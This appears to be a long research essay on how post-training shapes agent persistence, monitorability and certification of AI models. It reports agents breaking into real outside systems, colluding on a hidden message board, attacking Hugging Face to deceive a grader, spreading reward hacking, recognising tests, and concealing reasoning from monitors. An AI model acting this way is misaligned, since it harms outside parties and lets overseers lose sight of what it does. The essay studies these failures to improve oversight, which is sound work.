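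Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less and suspected an alignment test much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both could be true. A more careful model might also examine its surroundings more closely, and so notice both the outsider it might harm and the signs of a test. Test awareness and good behaviour would then rise together without one causing the other.

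Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of rollouts and almost never mentioned an alignment test. If Mythos 5.1 attacked at the same rate when unaware of being tested and never when aware, then by the average used for o3, it would have to be aware in about 99.5% of rollouts to reach an attack rate of 0.3%. By Anthropic's internal measure, awareness shaped a choice in only 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts. Those were different tests, and a hacking challenge may be easier to recognize as a test, but awareness alone does not seem to fully explain the low attack rate.

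The replay also suggests that alignment training may not explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver an attack in the new challenges, but in the replay it frequently continued one that was already under way. Its training may have taught it not to start such attacks without teaching it to stop them, or the new challenges may have looked more like alignment tests than the replay did. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but after reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of being tested may partly explain this too.

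Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the o3 experiment on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, removing passages about being tested from the models' reasoning. If attacks return, awareness was preventing them. If the rate stays near zero, better alignment becomes more likely, though the models could still be aware of the test without writing it down. Suppressing the belief inside the network could address that possibility, but the method is not yet reliable. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried to steer o3 between "evaluation" and "deployment", steering in either direction sometimes removed misaligned actions, so a change in behaviour need not come from a change in that belief.

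Testers could avoid tampering with the model by making the challenges more realistic. If this made Mythos 5.1 as unsuspicious as Mythos 5, both in its reasoning and when questioned afterwards, any remaining difference in attack rates would be much better evidence of improved alignment. UK AISI is working on more realistic simulations. Anthropic could also run the same challenges on checkpoints from before and after alignment training. If attacks fell among rollouts with no written or internal sign that the model suspected a test, the fall would be hard to explain by test awareness alone.

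## What the changes do to long autonomous work

Autonomous execution is work that a model carries out over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent might spend a night upgrading a company's software, making hundreds of tool calls and choosing the next step after each one. To do this well, it has to finish long tasks, recover from its own errors and stay within what the user authorised. Training that makes a model better at finishing tasks can also make it more likely to exceed what the user authorised.

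### Small error rates over many steps

If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance. On a test of single steps, the two models' scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

Many mistakes do no lasting damage if the agent notices them in time. If it makes a mistake on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps is:

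chance of finishing = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The table shows the result for a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps.

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A model that repairs 90% of its mistakes is as likely to finish a long task as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. The repair rate depends partly on planning style and tool habits, such as whether the model runs a test before moving on. If a penalty on tokens or tool calls lowered the rate from 90% to 80%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps would fall from 37% to 14%. But checking can also introduce errors. If the model repaired 90% of its mistakes but spoiled 0.2% of its correct steps by trying to fix them, its chance of finishing 100 steps would fall from 90% to 74%.

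The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. One wrong assumption early in a run can cause many later errors. When mistakes cluster in a few runs, the other runs finish more often than the formula predicts from the same average error rate.

Repairing mistakes helps much less when an agent exceeds its authorisation, because completing the task does not undo the harm of, for example, deleting a stranger's records. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its authorisation at each action, about 18% of runs with 2,000 actions will include at least one violation.

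### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, not to how long the model runs.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, cites 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) explained in a February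 progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, which is far from reliable. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 8.7 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes. On the same assumption, each doubling of the horizon means the model leaves half as many fatal mistakes unrepaired per hour of work. We can't tell from the horizon alone whether it makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

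The trend also cannot show how much of the gain comes from post-training, because successive models differ in their pretraining and scaffolds too, and developers may spend more on running them. Some evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found that progress had accelerated on three measures that mainly cover programming and mathematics, where RLVR is easy to apply. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

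### When permitted methods run out

Persistence, the tendency to keep trying after a setback, helps a model recover from errors, but it can also lead the model to try methods that aren't permitted when no permitted method works. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

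Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Obstacle | What it did | Anthropic's judgement |
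|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required publishing software on a public repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real, and acted recklessly |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Biased reading of the evidence, but some concern about real effects |
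| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the secret | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Knew the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information | Gave little thought to possible harm (preliminary finding) |

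Anthropic first described the incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further tests, it blamed recklessness (a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, without the context, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly identified evidence of real systems in its reasoning after only 1% of actions.

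Mythos 5 also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. The researchers replayed its run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, 55% when it had taken one turn since then, and 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. The reminders came after the attack had begun, so a rule at the start of a task might work better. But Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions, so an early rule could also lose its influence.

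Opus 4.7 took some action against the company in 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice prohibiting access lowered the rate to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read, without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator lowered the rate to zero. A model can therefore understand whom it is attacking and still be wrong about what its user has allowed.

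Some of the persistence came from the lack of a way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it lost its target, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. When the researchers gave the internal research model a working exit command and told it there was no penalty for quitting, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

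Without that option, the internal model's decision to stop was probably luck. In replays from the point where it had originally recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, about half the runs would end within 120 actions. If the same biased reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

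### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Agents were told that other methods would not count. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

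Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. They believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

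The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and those that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat.

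A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that the company had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could use more reasoning tokens. It concludes that persistence "is valuable, but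 can amplify misalignment".

Persistence on their own tasks does not explain why some agents sacrificed their chance of success to run experiments for others. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group. It hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero and agreed. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help, although many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances.

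A long-running agent's tendency to overstep depends on the setup it runs in as well as its weights. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using its production scaffold and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The message board changed both what the agents knew and whom they were working with, so the incident does not show how much each change mattered. Sumer Vaid's November 2026 study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested the effect of working alongside other agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose plans Vaid recorded in advance, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

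Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, so the agents were not simply learning that cheating would be accepted. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A developer who measured cheating only in agents working alone would badly underestimate how often they might cheat in a group. The agents' weights did not change during these experiments, so new training cannot explain the spread of cheating. But the models had all been through post-training already, which may have made them more likely to copy a teammate. Testing this would require running the same experiments on checkpoints from before and after training for teamwork.

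### How much post-training explains

Rewarding only success gives a model no reason to stop when it reaches a limit. Under GRPO, the only successful rollout in a group of eight receives an advantage of about +2.65. If the task is impossible and that rollout passed the check by breaking a rule, training favours it over the seven that failed without cheating.

OpenAI found rewards of this kind in the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. Such probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during that run, although the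 overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant.

These records show that the behaviour grew during post-training and that training sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI did not report a matching run without the faulty tasks, so it is unclear how much this training contributed to the later attack. OpenAI also believes that the improvised messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, but this is an inference.

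An experiment by Anthropic provides more direct evidence that training can make a model willing to attack. The researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the exploits easy, so that it tested willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that they had trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. The experiment does not show that such training produced the behaviour in OpenAI's model.

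Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of its training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so the training did not obviously encourage them. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume that uncertain surroundings are simulated because many of their training environments are.

There is better evidence that post-training can reduce the bias. Anthropic built some environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In the example with eight rollouts, this scoring reverses the rewards, so each honest rollout receives +0.38 and the rule-breaking rollout receives −2.65.

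The researchers compared two branches of Mythos 5's training that had split from the same checkpoint. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the split, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the branch with more environments that taught appropriate limits. The environments may not explain the whole gap, because the released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

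Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, because later experiments suggested that they were not particularly responsible for the laziness.

Results from newer models also suggest that a model can become more capable without overstepping more often. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were given simulated software, data and operations tasks that they could not complete within their sandbox, the isolated environment they had to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, while the more capable Mythos 5.1 never did. However, these were simulations, and Mythos 5.1 may have been more careful because it recognised a test.

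## What overseers can still see

When nobody approves each step of an agent's work, overseers have to judge the work from the evidence the agent leaves. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A language model leaves four main kinds of evidence, and training changes how much overseers can learn from each.

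| Evidence | What it can show | Training that adds to it | Training that takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | What the model did, and in what order | Rewards that encourage tool use, since every call leaves a record | Penalties for each call, which can move work inside the network |
| Written reasoning | Plans and reasons, often before the model acts | Examples with written plans; rewards for informative reasoning | Length penalties; graders that punish admissions |
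| Internal activations | Signs of things the model does not write | No established recipe | Further training, which may change the patterns a detector has learned |
| Final result | Whether the task appears to have succeeded | Rewards that match what the user wants | Rewards that encourage cheating or underperformance |

Each kind of evidence has gaps that another can fill. If an agent edits the tests and they pass, the test results don't reveal the edit, but the agent's tool calls do. Tool calls can show that an agent deleted a folder, and its reasoning may explain that it mistook the folder for a temporary copy. If a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, all four kinds of evidence may misrepresent its behavior in ordinary use.

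### When most alarms are false

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers typically use one AI model to monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad actions but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones.

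share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of alarms are false because good actions far outnumber bad ones. That share rises as the model's behaviour improves. If training cut bad actions to 1 in 100,000 and the monitor stayed the same, only about 0.09% of its alarms would be correct.

A second check on the flagged actions helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same two error rates and independent errors, it would still flag 81 bad actions and about 100 good ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If it cleared only half of the false alarms, because both monitors flagged the same harmless actions, only 1.6% of the remaining alarms would be correct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this general kind for the company's internal use, with activation probes, a model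 that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Readable reasoning can help a monitor miss fewer bad actions and raise fewer false alarms. It can reveal a bad plan behind an innocent-looking command, or show that the user asked for a command that looks alarming. When a model writes less reasoning, a monitor may therefore make more of both errors.

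### The argument for keeping reasoning readable

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, found that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a position paper published earlier that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations urged developers to protect this source of evidence.

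Nearly all leading models are transformers, which must use the text they write as working memory for any chain of reasoning steps longer than their stack of layers. A transformer processes each token through these layers from bottom to top. A later token can draw on what the network computed for earlier ones, but information can return from a higher layer to a lower one only through a token the model writes. A different architecture could remove this constraint.

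The worst harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model's attempt to copy itself elsewhere unnoticed, probably require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider this likely for many severe risks, though it remains an open question. But an agent with administrator rights can delete a database with one command, and such cases will become more common as people trust agents with more.

People can understand the text because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. Language drift threatens this premise, and the paper already warned in 2025 that more reinforcement learning might weaken the tendency.

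When training rewards only the outcome, it puts no direct pressure on the model's reasoning to look good, so the reasoning can contain an intention that would be penalised if it showed in the final answer. But training can still affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may change the reasoning too. Developers who use the chain of thought to find and fix faulty training tasks may also end up favouring, over many training runs, models whose cheating does not show there.

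Even if all four premises hold, they imply only that a model working on a hard enough task leaves a readable trace of some of its reasoning. The model could work out the incriminating part internally and write down only the harmless steps. A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although a suspicious one can be good evidence that something is wrong.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model that writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a faulty test could probably have exploited it without writing that. Monitors that rely on this propensity can catch real misbehaviour, but training can remove the propensity without making the model more capable. The paper leaves open how much of monitoring's success so far came from propensity and how much from necessity.

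One proposal is for developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. Under the proposal, a large improvement in alignment might still justify a small loss of monitorability. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, other things being equal, until researchers can get similar insight from a network's internals.

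Neither document recommends showing the raw chain of thought to the public. Publishing it would let users report problems, but it would also give developers a reason to train the model to make the text look presentable.

### Reasoning that stays inside the network

Unwritten reasoning is computation inside the network that solves part of a task without appearing in the chain of thought. Every language model does some of it. A model that replies "51" to "17 × 3" has calculated the answer without writing any steps. Overseers need to know how large a problem a model can solve this way.

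Post-training strongly affects whether a model writes down steps it could skip. Which steps it can skip also depends on its pretraining and architecture. A developer who avoids length penalties and never grades the reasoning text could still end up with a model that needs to write less than its predecessor.

The effect of architecture is easiest to see by counting layers. Suppose a network has 60 layers. It can perform at most 60 layer-steps in a row before it writes a token. If a new design runs the same layers four times for each token, the limit rises to 240. If the network instead passed a list of numbers from its top layer back to its bottom layer in place of a written word, 1,000 rounds would allow a chain of 60,000 steps with nothing to read. (Layers differ in how much they can compute, so these counts measure the room for hidden reasoning only roughly.)

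In its November 2026 study of the whole life of a model, from pretraining onwards, OpenAI found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next token))

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At 20%, its perplexity would be 5. Pretraining a model to lower its perplexity may also improve its unwritten reasoning, because much human text gives a conclusion without the working, and a model can predict the conclusion better if it does the working internally.

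draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better in many other ways as well, so a correlation across models cannot isolate the cause. But if the link is causal, a developer cannot keep improving its base models in the usual way and expect their need to write things down to stay the same. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

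OpenAI's study also covers controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models and found that none followed such instructions in more than 15.4% of cases. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still didn't comply. The finding mentioned earlier, that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, reversed this encouraging picture.

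OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability without written reasoning and its controllability are both imperfect proxies for monitorability. They measure what a model could leave out or reshape, but overseers need to know what it actually leaves out or reshapes. A model could score high on both and still habitually write out its full reasoning, or score low on both and write in jargon that nobody understands. The proxies are more useful as early warnings, because they can rise before any monitor starts to fail.

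### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the system card, OpenAI used Sol as the monitor, gave it three different views of each rollout, and scored it the same way as in the hint tests.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
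| Actions and final outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything the agent wrote and did | Less monitorable at most lengths of output |

Most of the loss in the chain of thought came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought more often than Sol. Astra writes much less than Sol at the same effort setting, so comparing texts of equal length understates the practical gap. At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

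In one health test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave a justification that appeared independent of the opinion. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

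The improvement in the action-only view is partly real. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned what had influenced them more often than Sol's did. In another, Astra scored better because it hid a violation less skilfully, and in two more the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Across these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

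UK AISI tested Astra's unwritten reasoning separately, and OpenAI published the results in the card. Without a chain of thought, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Like METR's measure, this is the length of problem the model solves half the time. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning text in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although this control weakened considerably over longer stretches.

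The institute did not have time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent and made no overall claim about it. Outside testers also had less of the model's reasoning to read than OpenAI did. On long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that UK AISI should have received were missing.

Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required. OpenAI therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The range of such tasks is growing if Astra can now solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Even when a task needs more reasoning, a model can write down useful, harmless-looking steps and leave out only the incriminating decision.

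The loss of monitorability also makes some of Astra's better alignment results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to spot. If a monitor's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, it would raise half as many correct flags even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but its size can't be determined from the number of flags.

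### The dispute over Astra

Criticism began before the release. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) responded to a press report that OpenAI was using a new technique that made models reveal less of their thinking. He argued that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible, even though better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack that had just happened. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported similar complaints from safety researchers. She pointed out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 position paper.

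In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepted much of the concern. He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works in new situations, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improved pretraining has also made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

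Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to reverse some of the loss, but he also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

Astra is harder to monitor, as critics say, but its long reasoning remains informative in most of OpenAI's tests, and a monitor that sees everything has more information than one that sees only actions. The 2025 paper recommended that developers measure any loss of monitorability, publish it and weigh it against other considerations. It did not rule out releasing a less monitorable model. OpenAI published its measurements, and the disagreement is mainly over whether the release was worth the loss.

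What developers should do about the jump in unwritten reasoning depends on its cause. None of Pachocki's three reasons is a change of architecture, but draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers more than once. If looping explains much of the jump, developers could agree to avoid or limit looping, but if better pretraining explains most of it, they would have to give up a much more general source of progress. OpenAI's published results do not establish how much each contributed to Astra.

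### Reporting how much computation is hidden

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described how developers could make this question easier to answer. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, a concept from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through human-readable text. In the simplified example above, this depth rises from 60 to 240 when the network loops its layers four times.

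Developers would report the approximate depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research includes internal prototypes because a company can drop a design more easily early in development. To protect trade secrets, a company could give the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. An outside evaluator could check the report without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to raise concerns.

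Depth measures how much room a network has for hidden reasoning, but a model may use little of it. Two models with the same depth can also differ greatly in what they can do without written reasoning, for example if one had much better pretraining. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing how much a new method improves ability without written reasoning to how much it improves overall ability. A method that improved both in the usual proportion would be less worrying than one that mainly improved ability without written reasoning.

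The depth measure is also incomplete for groups of agents. They could share parts of their internal memory directly, which might allow a lot of unreadable communication while adding little depth. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose such channels, publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and let outside experts review their evidence, for example every six months. Overseers could then see how quickly they are losing one source of evidence, but these measures would not replace that source.

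### Reading the network directly

The most direct replacement would be to read the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token, which exist whether or not the model writes anything. The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record activations from two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, then train a classifier to tell the groups apart and apply it to new cases. Probes take little enough compute to run on a large amount of activity, which makes them suitable for a first check.

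A probe can detect only what it learned from its training examples, and it may learn the wrong pattern. For example, the dishonesty probe in the sandbagging game also reacted to harmless double negatives. This makes the base-rate problem severe, because double negatives are much more common than sabotage.

Anthropic is developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, so that an overseer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. Jack Lindsey writes in the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that this kind of translation is proving tractable. The tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One difficulty is that a translation can be fluent and wrong, and the overseer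 has no readable original to compare it with.

Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors that have direct access to the network's internals. Developers would need to be as cautious with these monitors as with written reasoning. If they rewarded a model for not triggering such a monitor, the model might learn to change the activations the monitor reads without changing its behaviour.

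An unreliable activation monitor can still be useful alongside a text monitor if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, with independent errors. Investigating every action that either one flags would catch 84% of bad actions but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as one monitor alone. Investigating only the actions that both flag would catch 36% of bad actions, but if 1 action in 10,000 is bad, about 26% of the alarms would be right, compared with 0.6% for one monitor alone.

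Reading a model's text and reading its activations will sometimes fail together. Claude Mythos 5 argued itself into treating real people as simulated, and a model that sincerely believed this might show no intention to harm anyone in either its text or its activations. Overseers watching its actions would still see it send malicious code to a stranger's project, so they would need to keep monitoring what the agent does even if they had a much better view of the network's internals.

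## Can these traits be certified before release?

Someone monitoring a released agent may notice a harmful action too late to stop it. Certification would address part of that risk before release, through a formal finding that a model meets a stated standard under stated conditions. For example, an assessor might certify that a coding agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks of a specified kind. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification could give a credible signal of which AI systems deserve trust, but that established evaluation methods cannot yet support such a signal.

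The case for certification rests on five premises:

1. The trait has a definition and a threshold that separates passing from failing.
2. An assessor can measure the trait with a known margin of error.
3. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.
4. The model in use remains the model that the assessor certified.
5. The assessor has enough access to the model and enough independence from its developer.

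If any of them fails, a certificate can be accurate about the tests and still mislead the people who rely on it.

### Setting a threshold

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major risk-based framework for regulating AI sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It proposes that an authority set a maximum probability of failure and a range of altered inputs, and that the developer then use statistical testing to show that the system stays below the maximum. In a case study on automatic emergency braking, this method produced a certificate with a defined scope and a condition that triggers re-certification.

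These traits have no natural point of failure, unlike a brake, which fails if it doesn't stop the car in time. Writing a plan in 80% of tasks is not inherently safer or more dangerous than writing one in 40%, and frequent searches may be careful or wasteful. A threshold for either could therefore look arbitrary.

One way to set a threshold for certification is to work backwards from the harm a habit can do in a particular use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even this strict limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Similarly, if a coding agent will do 10 million tasks a year and its users can tolerate ten unauthorised deletions in that time,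 the threshold is one per million tasks. This method works for habits that can cause damage directly, such as reckless tool calls, but it works badly for most of planning style, because nobody knows how much harm corresponds to a given amount of look-ahead or backtracking.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each task with probability p. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

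(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations on more than 30 patients.

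A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could therefore still fail on up to 0.1% of tasks, or 1,000 in a million. To support the threshold of one in a million, an assessor would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failing should expect an even chance of a failure within the next period of the same length. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, which makes millions of short tests feasible, but not millions of tasks that each take an agent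 all night.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with 100 variants each, and the model behaves the same way in every variant of a scenario, the assessor has only 30 independent results and the limit is about 10%. If the grader catches a share c of failures, the limit becomes 3/(cn), so missing half of them doubles the limit.

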